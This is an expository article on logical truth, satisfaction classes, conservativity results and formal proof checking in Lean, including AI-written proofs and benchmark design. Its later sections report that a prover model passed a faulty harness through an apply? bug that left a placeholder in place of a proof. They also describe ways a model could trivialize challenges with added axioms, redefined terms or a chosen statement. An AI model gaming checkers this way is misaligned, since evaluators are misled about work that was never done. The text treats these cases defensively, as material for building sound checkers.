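| No quantifiers | Yes | Low; polynomial in the length of the sentence | "17 × 23 = 391" |
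| Bounded quantifiers | Yes | Up to b^k checks for k quantifiers with bound b | "Every even number from 4 to 100 is the sum of two primes" |
| First-order queries over a finite table | Yes | Low for a fixed query; PSPACE-complete if query and table both vary | "Every supplier has shipped something" |
| Presburger arithmetic | Yes | At least doubly exponential in the worst case; triply exponential time is enough | "3-cent and 5-cent stamps can make up any postage of 8 cents or more" |
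| Real algebra | Yes | At least exponential in the worst case; doubly exponential time is enough | "x² + 1 ≥ 2x for every real x" |
| Existential claims (Σ₁) | No, but a witness confirms a true one | Often low with a witness; no computable limit on the search for one | "Some x, y and z satisfy y³ + z³ = x³ + 42" |
| Universal claims (Π₁) | No, but a counterexample refutes a false one | Often low with a counterexample; no computable limit on the search for one | "n² + n + 41 is prime for every n" |
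| All of arithmetic | No | No procedure covers every sentence | "There are infinitely many primes p for which p + 2 is also prime" |

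## Satisfaction classes: what the clauses settle and what they leave open

No formula of arithmetic defines arithmetical truth, but logicians can add "true" to the language as a new, undefined word and take Tarski's clauses as axioms about it. These axioms yield the T-sentence for any single sentence that someone could write down. They yield much less about all sentences at once. For example, they don't imply that every sentence provable in Peano arithmetic (PA) is true. The soundness of a truth checker is also a claim about all sentences, so it matters which claims of this kind follow from the clauses.

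To show that a general claim does not follow from the clauses, logicians look for a structure in which the clauses hold and the claim fails. These counterexamples come from nonstandard models, because in the standard model only one set of sentences obeys the clauses.

### Sentences of nonstandard length

A nonstandard model of PA contains the ordinary numbers and also elements larger than all of them. We can show that such models exist by adding a new name c to the language, with the axioms c > 0, c > 1, c > 2 and so on. Any finite number of these axioms hold in the standard model if c names a large enough number. By the compactness theorem of first-order logic, a list of axioms has a model whenever every finite part of it has one. So PA has a model in which c is larger than every ordinary number. Every element except 0 has a predecessor, so counting down from c gives c − 1, c − 2 and so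 on, without ever reaching an ordinary number.

PA represents sentences by numbers called codes, so a nonstandard model of PA also contains codes of infinitely long "sentences". Let D(1) be the false sentence 0 ≠ 0, and let D(n + 1) be (D(n) ∨ 0 ≠ 0), where ∨ means "or". PA proves that D(n) has a code for every n, so for any nonstandard element c, the model has an element that codes D(c), a disjunction with c copies of 0 ≠ 0. Nobody could write D(c) out, but its code has every property that PA proves of the codes of sentences. Engström (2002) asks "When is a nonstandard sentence true?" in *Satisfaction classes in nonstandard models of first-order arithmetic*.

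Tarski's clauses do not directly settle whether D(c) is true. Since 0 ≠ 0 is false, the clause for "or" makes D(c) true if and only if D(c − 1) is true, which in turn depends on D(c − 2), and so on. The same procedure takes D(100) to D(1) in 99 steps and shows that D(100) is false, but it never gets from D(c) to D(1).

### Full, partial and inductive classes

A satisfaction class in a model M is a set of pairs, each made up of a formula of M and an assignment, that obeys Tarski's clauses. Wcisło (2021), in *Full satisfaction classes, definability, and automorphisms*, distinguishes several kinds:

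- A *full* satisfaction class covers every formula of M, including those of nonstandard length.
- A *partial* one covers only some formulas, but it must cover the immediate parts of every formula it covers, because the clauses refer to them.
- An *inductive* one, full or partial, preserves induction. If a property holds of 0 and passes from each x to x + 1, then it holds of every element of M, even if the description of the property mentions the satisfaction class.

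The partial truth predicates of arithmetic are examples of partial inductive classes. The predicate for sentences without unbounded quantifiers also covers D(c) and makes it false. PA proves this by induction, because the predicate is a formula of arithmetic.

A set of sentences can replace the set of pairs, because M has a numeral for each of its elements. Some authors call such a set a truth class. Truth classes correspond closely to satisfaction classes, apart from some technical conditions.

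Abraham Robinson first studied truth for nonstandard sentences in 1963. According to Engström, Robinson described two ways of defining it and showed that they give conflicting results. Stanisław Krajewski introduced satisfaction classes in 1976 and proved that a single model can have many of them. Kotlarski (1991) reports in *Full Satisfaction Classes* that some countable models have as many full satisfaction classes as there are real numbers. Each class satisfies every clause, but any two differ on some sentence.

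Full satisfaction classes on the same model M can disagree only about sentences of nonstandard length. For a sentence of ordinary finite length, the induction that makes Tarski's satisfaction relation unique still works, so every full satisfaction class on M gives the sentence its truth value in M.

### Which models have a full satisfaction class

Many nonstandard models have no full satisfaction class because they are not *recursively saturated*. A model is recursively saturated if, for every list of conditions on an element x that a program can generate, a single element meets the whole list whenever some element meets each finite part of it. The conditions may mention finitely many fixed elements of the model. One such list contains, for every formula F, the condition "if F holds of exactly one element, then x is larger than that element". Any finite number of these conditions are easy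 to meet together, so a recursively saturated model must contain an element larger than every element that a formula singles out. Some nonstandard models of PA have no such element, because formulas single out all of their elements.

Henryk Kotlarski, Krajewski and Alistair Lachlan proved in 1981 that every countable recursively saturated model of PA has a full satisfaction class. Lachlan also proved the converse, that every nonstandard model with a full satisfaction class is recursively saturated. A countable nonstandard model therefore has a full satisfaction class exactly when it is recursively saturated. Recursive saturation is not enough for uncountable models, since Stuart Smith found one that is recursively saturated but has no full satisfaction class.

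Lachlan's theorem is easy to prove for inductive classes, but it was a surprise that it holds without induction. Kossak and Wcisło (2018) present his idea as follows in *Disjunctions with stopping conditions*. Given a list of conditions, rank each formula by how far down the list its solutions are guaranteed to go. A formula has rank 5 if its solutions all meet the first five conditions but do not all meet the sixth. A formula with no solutions has the lowest rank, and one whose solutions meet every condition has infinite rank. Lachlan found a way to turn any formula of less than infinite rank into one of higher rank. Repeating this c times gives formulas G(0), G(1), ..., G(c). If none of them had infinite rank, the ranks of G(c), G(c − 1), G(c − 2), ... would go down forever. This is impossible because there are only finitely many ranks below any ordinary number. So one of the formulas has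 infinite rank, and any solution of it meets every condition.

### The clauses prove nothing new about numbers

The theory CT⁻ ("CT-minus", for "compositional truth") consists of PA, a new predicate T for "is the code of a true sentence", and Tarski's clauses as axioms for T. For example, the clause for "and" becomes the axiom that for all sentences A and B, A ∧ B is true if and only if A is true and B is true. The minus sign means that induction applies only to formulas without T. In a nonstandard model, "all sentences" includes those of nonstandard length, so a model of CT⁻ is a model of PA together with a full truth class.

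Additional axioms are *conservative* over PA if they prove no statement of arithmetic that PA does not already prove. CT⁻ is conservative over PA. Logicians originally derived results of this kind from the theorem of Kotlarski, Krajewski and Lachlan. Ali Enayat and Albert Visser later found a simpler method, which Enayat (2023), in *Curious Satisfaction Classes*, describes as a compactness and elementary chain argument. In outline:

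1. Start with any model M of PA. For each formula F of M, introduce a new predicate for the set of assignments that satisfy F. Write down Tarski's clauses as axioms that connect the predicate for F with the predicates for its immediate parts.
2. Consider any finite number of these axioms. They can hold in M itself. If the clause for a formula is not among them, choose any set of assignments for that formula. Then let the listed clauses determine the remaining sets, working from shorter formulas to longer ones.
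3. By compactness, all the axioms hold together in some extension M₁ of M that agrees with M about every sentence of arithmetic. M₁ has a satisfaction class for the formulas of M, but it may also contain new formulas.
4. Repeat the process for the new formulas, keeping all earlier verdicts. After infinitely many rounds, the union of all the models has a full satisfaction class.

Conservativity follows. If PA does not prove a sentence A, then A is false in some model of PA. The construction extends this model to a model of CT⁻ in which A is still false, so CT⁻ does not prove A either.

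The clauses barely shorten proofs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Enayat, Mateusz Łełyk and Bartosz Wcisło showed in 2020 that a program can convert any CT⁻ proof of an arithmetical sentence into a PA proof in polynomial time. But by Lachlan's theorem, the clauses rule out many models. Xiong (2025), in *The Strength of Compositional Truth*, proves that the clauses are also conservative over a fragment of arithmetic with no induction axioms and still force nonstandard models to be recursively saturated, so the saturation must come from the clauses themselves.

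### What induction for truth adds

The theory CT adds induction for all formulas that contain T. It proves new statements about numbers, including the consistency of PA. Wcisło and Łełyk, in *Strong and Weak Truth Principles*, sketch the argument:

1. Every axiom of PA is true. This is easy for the few axioms about adding one, addition and multiplication. PA also has an induction axiom for each formula F, which states that F holds of every number if it holds of 0 and passes from each x to x + 1. In CT, induction applies to the property "F(x) is true". The clauses turn this into the truth of the induction axiom for F, and F can be any formula.
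2. The rules of proof preserve truth. If A and "if A then B" are true, for example, then so is B.
3. By induction on the number of steps in a proof, every sentence that PA proves is true. This statement is called *global reflection*.
4. The sentence 0 = 1 is not true, so PA does not prove it, and PA is consistent.

By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. CT is therefore not conservative over PA.

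CT⁻ cannot carry out step 3, because the property "every sentence with a proof of at most n steps is true" contains T. For each theorem of PA, CT⁻ can prove that the theorem is true by proving it and applying its T-sentence, but CT⁻ cannot prove the general statement that all theorems of PA are true.

Proving new arithmetic requires both the clauses and induction for formulas containing T. Xiong compares CT with a theory whose only axioms for truth are the T-sentences of arithmetic, together with full induction for formulas containing T. That theory is also conservative over PA, and it does not prove general laws such as the one about A ∧ B.

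A small amount of induction for truth is enough to prove global reflection. Among formulas containing T, CT₀ ("CT-zero") allows induction only for those in which every quantifier has a bound. Kotlarski claimed in 1986 that CT₀ proves global reflection, but Richard Heck and Visser later found a serious gap in his proof. *Notes on bounded induction for the compositional truth predicate* (Wcisło and Łełyk, 2017) then showed that CT₀ is not conservative over PA, and *Model Theory and Proof Theory of the Global Reflection Principle* (Łełyk, 2022) repaired the proof of global reflection. Adding global reflection to CT⁻ also makes bounded induction for truth provable, so CT⁻ with global reflection is the same theory as CT₀.

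### Long falsehoods that count as true

Kotlarski, Krajewski and Lachlan already knew that a full satisfaction class can give absurd verdicts on long sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four kinds of sentence that can count as true for some infinitely large a:

- 0 ≠ 0 ∨ 0 ≠ 0 ∨ ... ∨ 0 ≠ 0, with a disjuncts
- ∃v₀ ∃v₁ ... ∃vₐ (0 ≠ 0)
- ¬¬...¬ (0 ≠ 0), with 2a negation signs
- F(0) ∧ ¬F(0 + 0), for a suitable formula F of nonstandard length

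Each of these would be false at any ordinary length. D(c) shows how the disjunction can be true. Suppose a truth class makes D(c), D(c − 1), D(c − 2) and so on true, and makes D(1), D(2), D(3) and all the others of ordinary length false. Every D(n) then has the same truth value as D(n − 1), as the clause requires. A false disjunction is never followed immediately by a true one, because the ordinary numbers have no largest member and the infinitely large ones have no smallest.

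We can show that this arrangement is possible by using the Enayat–Visser method with "D(c) is true" added to the axioms. Any finite set of clauses connects D(c) to only finitely many of its predecessors, and we can make all of these true without affecting D(1).

Induction for T rules this out. In CT, if some D(n) were true, there would be a smallest such n. It could not be 1, so D(n − 1) would be false, and the clause for "or" would fail at D(n).

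The errors can be widespread. Abdul-Quader and Łełyk (2023), in *Pathologies in satisfaction classes*, recount that every countable model of PA has an extension that agrees with it on all of arithmetic and has a truth class making every disjunction of nonstandard length true. They also determine which countable models have such a truth class without being extended. By contrast, Enayat's *Curious Satisfaction Classes* shows that every countable recursively saturated model has full truth classes that evaluate disjunctions correctly within a range extending far into the infinitely large numbers. These classes also make true every sentence that follows from true sentences by a proof within that range. The range can be as large as one likes, but in general it cannot be the whole model.

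CT⁻ cannot prove global reflection, because in some models all the clauses hold and global reflection fails. If PA is consistent, then by Gödel's theorem it has models where the sentence "PA is inconsistent" is true. Such a model contains a "proof" of 0 = 1 with infinitely many lines. If the model is also countable and recursively saturated, it has a full truth class that makes every axiom of PA true, but the last line of the proof is still false. Since the rules preserve truth, that line must depend on an earlier false line, which depends on a still earlier one, and so on. Tracing the error back never leads to a false axiom or a faulty step.

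### The boundary between weak and strong axioms

Adding some general statements about truth to CT⁻ makes it possible to prove new theorems about numbers, while adding others does not. Enayat named the line between the two kinds the *Tarski boundary*. Statements that look almost trivial turned out to fall on both sides of it.

*Disjunctive correctness* is the statement that a disjunction of any length is true if and only if at least one of its disjuncts is true. For two disjuncts this is one of Tarski's clauses, and for any particular finite number it follows from applying that clause repeatedly. Enayat and Visser claimed in a 2011 working paper that adding disjunctive correctness to CT⁻ is conservative, but Cezary Cieśliński, Łełyk and Wcisło found a gap in the proof in 2013. Enayat and Pakhomov then showed in *Truth, Disjunction, and Induction* (2018) that the addition is not conservative,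 because CT⁻ with disjunctive correctness is exactly CT₀ and so proves that PA is consistent.

Disjunctive correctness has two halves, and *The two halves of disjunctive correctness* (Cieśliński, Łełyk and Wcisło, 2021) showed that they differ greatly in strength. The half "a disjunction with a true disjunct is true" is conservative, because every countable model of PA extends to one where every disjunction of nonstandard length is true, and this half holds automatically in such models. The other half, "a true disjunction has a true disjunct", is equivalent to full disjunctive correctness.

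Their proof uses this second half as a substitute for induction. Take a sequence of sentences A(0), A(1), ..., A(n), where n may be infinitely large. Suppose A(0) is true, and A(j) is true whenever A(j − 1) is. The aim is to show that all the sentences are true. Let B(0) be A(0), and for larger j let B(j) be A(j) ∨ E(j), where E(j) is the disjunction ¬B(0) ∨ ... ∨ ¬B(j − 1).

1. Every B(j) is true. B(0) is true by assumption. If a later B(j) were false, then A(j) and E(j) would both be false. Since the last disjunct of E(j) is ¬B(j − 1), B(j − 1) would be true, and the rest of the disjunction, E(j − 1), would be false. The truth of B(j − 1) would then have to come from A(j − 1). But if A(j − 1) is true, so is A(j), which is a contradiction.
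2. Now suppose that some A(j) is false. Since B(j) is true, E(j) must be true. A true disjunction has a true disjunct, so some ¬B(i) is true. This contradicts step 1.

Hence every A(j) is true. Step 1 compares only neighbouring sentences, so it needs no induction. Cieśliński and colleagues then derive bounded induction for T, and with it global reflection. Their version of CT⁻ has an extra axiom for exchanging terms with equal values, such as 0 and 0 + 0. Enayat noted in 2023 that it was unclear whether the result holds without this axiom.

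The following table shows on which side of the boundary various additions to CT⁻ fall.

| Statement added to CT⁻ | Conservative over PA? |
|---|---|
| Every axiom of PA is true | Yes |
| Joining any number of copies of one sentence with "or" does not change its truth value | Yes |
| Adding any even number of negation signs does not change a sentence's truth value | Yes |
| A disjunction with a true disjunct is true | Yes |
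| Every propositional tautology is true | Unknown |
| A true disjunction has a true disjunct | No |
| Whatever follows from true sentences by propositional logic is true | No |
| Every theorem of pure first-order logic is true | No |
| Every theorem of PA is true | No |

All four non-conservative statements are equivalent to CT₀. Nobody has found a natural addition that is non-conservative and weaker than CT₀. The question about tautologies dates from 2010, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still listed it as open in November 2025.

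Adding the right conservative axioms to CT⁻ rules out the truth of D(c) and other disjunctions that repeat a single false sentence. But every conservative extension of CT⁻ has some model with a true disjunction whose disjuncts are all false and not all the same. Otherwise the extension would prove that every true disjunction has a true disjunct, which would make it non-conservative.

Some strong principles of reasoning about T are conservative over PA. One is *collection*, the principle that if for every x below a there is some y with a given property, then a single bound lies above a suitable y for each of these x. *Local collection scheme and end-extensions of models of compositional truth* (2020) shows that a restricted form of collection for T is conservative over PA, while the corresponding form of induction is not. Wcisło proved in 2025 that even full collection for T is conservative.

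Philosophers use these results in a dispute about deflationism, the view that "true" is only a device for generalizing, as in "everything Tarski said about truth is true". In the late 1990s Stewart Shapiro and Jeffrey Ketland argued that, on this view, axioms for truth should not prove new facts about numbers. Deflationists can answer that the new facts come from the extra induction and not from truth. This answer is harder to maintain if the principle "a true disjunction has a true disjunct" is enough to prove new facts, because the principle looks like a plain statement about truth. Kentaro Fujimoto made this kind of argument in 2022, and Leon Horsten and others have since criticized it.

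Recent work extends the subject to ZF set theory, in which mathematicians can carry out nearly all of ordinary mathematics. In *Tarskian Truth Theories over Set Theory*, Enayat (2026) shows that over ZF one can conservatively add principles which imply that everything that follows logically from true sentences is true. Over PA, by contrast, the same statement proves the consistency of PA, because it implies that the induction axioms are true. If F(0) is true and F(x) implies F(x + 1) for every x, then F(a) follows in about a steps of pure logic, for any a. ZF has axioms whose truth does not follow from logic in this way, notably *replacement*, which says that the values of a function on a set form a set. Enayat proves that "every theorem of ZF is true" has the same strength, over the clauses, as two simpler statements combined, that every replacement axiom is true and that every true disjunction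 has a true disjunct.

### From nonstandard models to actual checkers

A running checker cannot output any of these long falsehoods, because a program only receives sentences of ordinary finite length. The clauses give each such sentence a single truth value, even if it has a trillion symbols. So if a program applies the clauses correctly and stops, its verdict is provably correct.

A satisfaction class that makes D(c) true violates no clause anywhere, so a software bug that appears only on very long inputs is a weak analogy for it. If a real program evaluates D(10) correctly and D(1,000,000) wrongly, there is a first n at which its answer is wrong. There the program violates the clause for "or", and a tester could in principle find the violation.

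The results apply directly to proofs about checkers, such as a proof that whenever a checker returns "true", the sentence is true. How strong a theory the proof needs depends on which sentences the checker accepts as input. PA can prove this for an evaluator of sentences with only bounded quantifiers, because arithmetic defines truth for these sentences and PA has induction for that definition.

A checker that accepts exactly the sentences provable in PA is sound if every theorem of PA is true, a statement called global reflection. PA cannot express this statement because it has no truth predicate for its own language. CT⁻ can express it but not prove it, and CT₀ proves it. PA cannot prove even the weaker claim that the checker never accepts 0 = 1, since that claim amounts to the consistency of PA. Gödel's theorem applies in the same way to ZF and to any other consistent theory that contains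 enough arithmetic and whose axioms a program can recognize. To prove that a checker accepting all theorems of such a theory is sound, one must therefore use assumptions that the theory does not supply, and one can then ask whether those assumptions are true.

Two useful tasks are still possible despite this limit. A programmer can prove within PA that the checker's code follows the rules of proof correctly, so that it accepts only sentences that PA proves. This statement is about symbols and does not mention truth. A user who receives a proof of a sentence A can also conclude A from the axioms of PA without global reflection. Global reflection matters to someone who has only the verdict "accepted" and wants to infer A from it. PA does not support that inference in general, because by Löb's theorem it proves "if PA proves A, then A" only when it already proves A.

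Someone who accepts PA needs to assume only a little more. If the induction axioms seem right because induction holds for any definite property of numbers, and "F(x) is true" is such a property, then induction for T is also acceptable, and global reflection follows. But this will not persuade anyone who doubts PA, because the proof that PA's theorems are true starts from PA's axioms.

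## Checking proofs when truth cannot be evaluated

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Like Goldbach's conjecture, it is a universal claim, which a search could refute but never confirm. If a model outputs a claim like this, a checker can require a proof and check that instead.

A *formal proof* is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. People and models write these proofs in a *proof assistant* such as Lean, where a small program called the *proof kernel* checks each step.

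### Evaluating a sentence and checking a proof

Even a sentence as simple as ∀x (0 + x = x) shows the difference. An evaluator removes the quantifier and tests 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 0 + 2 = 2 and so on. Because every test succeeds, the program never stops.

PA's axioms for addition are t + 0 = t and t + S(u) = S(t + u). They do not include 0 + x = x, but a short proof derives it:

1. 0 + 0 = 0, by the first axiom.
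2. Assume that 0 + x = x.
3. 0 + S(x) = S(0 + x), by the second axiom.
4. 0 + S(x) = S(x), by lines 2 and 3.
5. If 0 + x = x, then 0 + S(x) = S(x), by lines 2 to 4.
6. For every x, 0 + x = x, by induction from lines 1 and 5.

To check line 6, a program confirms that lines 1 and 5 have the form that induction requires. It then checks those two lines in the same way and continues until it reaches axioms and the assumption in line 2. The program only compares strings of symbols, so it can check the proof even though x has infinitely many values.

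Evaluators and proof checkers are both recursive, but an evaluator moves from a sentence to its parts, while a proof checker moves from a conclusion to the lines that support it. An evaluator can read the parts off the sentence, but a checker must be given the supporting lines. For example, one rule derives B from A and "if A then B", and A can be any sentence, so someone has to think of a useful one. No program can compute, for every sentence that PA proves, a limit on the length of its shortest proof, just as none can compute how far to search for a solution to an equation.

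In Lean, a proof is a single large expression, and the kernel works out from its parts which statement it proves. Users usually write *tactics*, commands that run small programs to construct this expression, instead of writing it by hand. A faulty tactic may construct a faulty proof, but this does no harm as long as the kernel checks the result.

### What a proof establishes, and what a missing proof does not

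An accepted proof shows that the formal statement follows from the axioms. Since the inference rules preserve truth, the statement is true if the axioms are. But the formal statement may still differ from the one its author intended. *LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a valid proof of the wrong theorem as the most damaging kind of failure when AI agents formalize research papers.

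Consistent axioms can still prove false sentences. If PA is consistent, adding the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" keeps it consistent, and a kernel for this extended theory could work perfectly and still accept a false sentence.

If Lean's axioms are consistent, a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is enough to show that the theorem is true. If the theorem were false, some positive integers a, b, c and n, with n > 2, would satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. Lean could confirm this by calculation, so its axioms would prove both the theorem and its negation. The same argument works for any claim that a single checkable counterexample would refute. It does not work for the claim that there are infinitely many primes p for which p + 2 is also prime, because no single calculation would refute it.

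Lean's axioms go well beyond PA. Three named axioms, including the axiom of choice, appear in nearly every large proof, and the kernel's rules contain further assumptions about infinite collections. Mario Carneiro showed in 2019 that Lean's logic is consistent if and only if ZFC set theory stays consistent after adding any finite number of inaccessible cardinals, a kind of very large infinite set. Most mathematicians accept that Lean's logic is consistent, but Lean cannot prove this, for the same reason that PA cannot prove its own consistency.

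A sound checker can return "false" only if it receives a proof of the negation. If it receives no proof either way, it has to abstain. Whatever consistent axioms it uses, it will have to abstain on some true sentences of arithmetic, by Gödel's first incompleteness theorem.

### Proofs of millions of lines

In 2026, AI agents produced formal proofs far too long for anyone to read. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* presents the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem. The company published the proof on September 4, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic reported that Claude agents formalized Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). Dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, with occasional high-level instructions from one researcher. They proved 30,300 intermediate theorems, and the final proof uses 29,500 of them.

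The project's contribution was the checking, not new mathematics, since the agents followed a simplified version of the proof that Andrew Wiles published in 1995. Wiles had first presented a proof in June 1993, and two months into the review a referee's question exposed a gap that took him about a year to repair.

The company Axiom Math released an even longer proof on October 26, 2026, of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof takes up roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), its staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

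Most of the errors this work found in the published proof were minor, such as misprints and missing hypotheses, but 34 discrepancies needed more attention. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report a problem in a published argument for the theorem, and avoid it by proving the theorem another way. The classification still holds, but mathematicians had relied for decades on a proof with a faulty step.

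Formal checking can also catch errors in a model's own proofs. In *Optimal Bounds for an Erdős Problem on Matching Integers to Distinct Multiples*, van Doorn, Li and Tang (2026) started from a draft by ChatGPT. The draft needed a function that never gives the same output for two different inputs, but the one it proposed sometimes did. They learned of the mistake only after Aristotle, an AI system for formal proofs, had completed a Lean version. They were confused, because a flawed proof should have been impossible to formalize. When they translated the Lean proof back into ordinary mathematics, they found that Aristotle had replaced the function with one that works.

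Checking a proof takes much less computation than writing one. Anthropic's agents generated about six billion tokens (short pieces of text) for the Fermat proof, which is more than five times as long as Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean. In Lean's Kernel Arena, a public comparison of proof checkers, the official kernel checks all of Mathlib in about 34 minutes of processor time, and the fastest alternative takes 63 seconds.

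### From checkable answers to formal proofs

Benchmarks built on unsolved problems have no answer key, so their designers need another way to recognize a solution. Two earlier benchmarks, HorizonMath and *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, ask for a concrete object, such as a graph or a polynomial, that is hard to find but easy for a program to test. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, require a Lean proof of a conjecture or of its negation. They give four reasons for the change:

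- Most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement, and no single object would settle them.
- Passing a test may fall short of proof. HorizonMath, for example, accepts a formula if its value agrees with a known number to high precision.
- Someone has to write a separate testing program for many of the problems, and these programs contain errors. *FrontierMath: Open Problems* removed two problems in July 2026 because their programs could not reliably recognize correct solutions.
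- If the object does not exist, nobody can solve the problem. The designers of *FrontierMath: Open Problems* estimate that this affects 10 to 40% of their problems.

One of the benchmark's 68 conjectures, made by Paul Erdős in 1931, concerns sets of n whole numbers between 1 and N in which no two subsets have the same sum, such as {1, 2, 4, 8}. Erdős conjectured that there is a fixed c > 0 for which N is always at least c × 2ⁿ. Refuting this requires showing that for every positive c, some set has an N smaller than c × 2ⁿ. No single set can show that, so a program that tests sets could not recognize a solution. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra refuted the conjecture with a general argument that does not give how large n has to be for a given c.

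That result came from additional attempts with larger budgets. In the main test, Adamczewski and Bloom gave each of five models one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra proved one conjecture and disproved another, and the other four models settled none. Across all attempts, GPT-6 Astra settled five conjectures.

The repeated attempts also show that a model's failure to produce a proof is weak evidence that none exists. GPT-6 Astra proved two of the conjectures in only one of three attempts each, so its two failures on each did not mean that there was no proof. A model may also find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean, especially if the argument relies on published results that Mathlib lacks.

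Some of the conjectures may have no proof. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem is to find the smallest number of colors needed to color the plane so that no two points at distance 1 have the same color. Mathematicians know the answer is 5, 6 or 7, if there is a definite answer, but Adamczewski and Bloom note that the answer may be independent of the axioms of set theory.

### What the user has to trust

Anyone who relies on an accepted proof also relies on the software and axioms behind it. Logicians and programmers call these the *trusted base*.

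A bug in the kernel could make it accept a false theorem. The Kernel Arena tests about three dozen checkers on 97 invalid and 150 valid proofs. The official kernel classifies all of them correctly, but several of the others accept some invalid proofs. Passing the tests does not prove that a kernel is correct, but a user can reduce the risk by requiring several independently written kernels to accept the same proof. This can also reject valid proofs, since two of the additional kernels that ship with Lean accept only 144 of the 150 valid proofs.

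Lean lets anyone declare a new axiom and cite it in a proof. If a file declares the statement to be proved as an axiom, the proof takes one line. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) flagged 199 unsound axioms in ProverBench, a benchmark of 325 problems. A milder problem comes from `sorry`, a placeholder that lets authors postpone part of a proof. Lean's editor still marks a theorem as successful when it depends on another theorem whose proof is a placeholder, according to *Validating a Lean Proof* in the Lean Language Reference. A command that lists all the axioms behind a theorem reveals both problems.

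Lean can prove some statements by running a decision procedure, which puts evaluation inside a proof. For example, the kernel can evaluate a claim with only bounded quantifiers by its own rules. This is slow, so Lean also has the `native_decide` option, which compiles the procedure into machine code, runs it and adds the result as an axiom. The kernel does not repeat the calculation.

The user then has to trust the compiler as well. Lean's libraries contain annotations that make the compiler replace a definition with faster code. If the faster code disagrees with the definition in even one case, `native_decide` can prove a contradiction, from which every statement follows. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that compiler bugs and such replacements have both led to proofs of contradictions. Since version 4.29, Lean has added a separate axiom for each `native_decide` calculation, so a proof's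 list of axioms shows how many results it takes from the compiler.

The evaluation harness is the software that runs a model, passes its output to Lean and records the verdict. It can record a wrong verdict even when the kernel works. This happened with `apply?`, a tactic that searches the library for a theorem that completes the current step. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, `apply?` could leave a placeholder in the proof without recording an error. If a second fault then stopped Lean before it sent the theorem to the kernel, the usual warning about placeholders never appeared. Lean reported no errors, and a harness that looked only for errors counted the theorem as proved.

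Ammanamanchi and colleagues found the bug in at least three proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean. One was for a 2005 Putnam competition problem that asks for a proof that a × b ≤ n for certain matrices. The model used `apply?` to justify this inequality, so the placeholder stood in for the entire proof. Reinforcement learning rewards any output that the harness accepts, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues expect models trained this way to exploit every such loophole.

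### Checking proofs from an untrusted source

On the Lean community's forum, Rute (2025) proposed an official tool that would check finished proofs in a trusted kernel and track their axioms. The organization that develops Lean later released such a tool, Comparator. In December 2025, Rute still described it as a beta version at best (*Does anyone use Comparator?*, 2025), but FrontierMath Erdős relies on it for every verdict.

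Lean's *Comparator* takes two files. The user writes a challenge file that contains the statement and a placeholder for its proof, and the model supplies a solution file. Comparator then does the following:

1. It compiles both files in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what a program can change. Lean files can run arbitrary code while they compile, so a malicious solution could otherwise alter the verdict or the user's computer.
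2. It confirms that the solution proves exactly the statement in the challenge. Every definition that the statement depends on has to match too, since a model could otherwise make the statement trivial by redefining one of its words.
3. It rejects any proof that uses an axiom outside a permitted list, normally Lean's three standard axioms.
4. It sends the whole solution through the kernel again, whatever Lean reported earlier. In its strictest mode, it uses several kernels.

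A proof by `native_decide` fails at step 3 because of the axioms it adds. Comparator's documented procedure suggests that it would catch the `apply?` bug, although Ammanamanchi and colleagues list that bug among the problems Comparator does not solve. The bug kept the theorem from reaching the kernel, so Lean never recorded it, and Comparator would find it missing from the solution.

Users of Comparator still have to trust Comparator, its sandbox, the operating system, the kernels and the consistency of Lean's logic. They also have to write the challenge carefully. Suppose a challenge asks the model to fill in a statement X and prove "the Riemann hypothesis holds if and only if X". Its author expects X to be "true" or "false", but a model can choose the Riemann hypothesis itself as X, which makes the proof trivial. Lean's documentation uses this example to warn that a person or another program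 has to review any solution that fills in a definition. FrontierMath Erdős avoids the problem by fixing both acceptable statements in advance, the conjecture and its negation.

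## Checking claims about program code

A language model that writes a function usually adds a description, such as "this function returns the sorted list". Checking that description requires an exact definition of what the code does. Tarski's method can supply one, because a programming language also has a fixed grammar and builds long commands from shorter ones.

### The meaning of a program

A program's *state* is a complete record of the values its variables hold at one moment while it runs, so it is the same kind of object as Tarski's assignment. A formula is true or false in a state, and a command turns one state into another. Around 1970 Dana Scott and Christopher Strachey developed *denotational semantics*, in which the meaning of each command is a function from states to states, computed from the meanings of the command's parts.

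A language with four constructions is enough to show the pattern. Here ⟦C⟧(a) is the state that results from running the command C in state a, if C finishes.

| Command | Clause in symbols | Clause in words |
|---|---|---|
| x := t | ⟦x := t⟧(a) = a[x↦val(t, a)] | Calculate t and store the result in x. |
| C ; D | ⟦C ; D⟧(a) = ⟦D⟧(⟦C⟧(a)) | Run C, then run D in the resulting state. |
| if F then C else D | ⟦C⟧(a) if a ⊨ F, and ⟦D⟧(a) otherwise | Test F and run one of the two commands. |
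| while F do C | a if not a ⊨ F, and ⟦while F do C⟧(⟦C⟧(a)) otherwise | If F fails, stop. If F holds, run C and start the loop again. |

The first three clauses work like Tarski's, since their right sides contain only shorter commands, but the right side of the loop clause contains the whole loop again.

Suppose the variables hold integers and the loop is "while x ≠ 0 do x := x − 2". From x = 6, the clause leads to 4, 2 and 0, where the loop stops. From x = 5, it leads to 3, 1, −1, −3 and so on forever. The clause alone doesn't settle what the loop's function does with 5, because a function with no result for 5 satisfies it, and so does a function that sets x to 0 from every starting value. Tarski's clauses left the infinitely long disjunction D(c) open in the same way.

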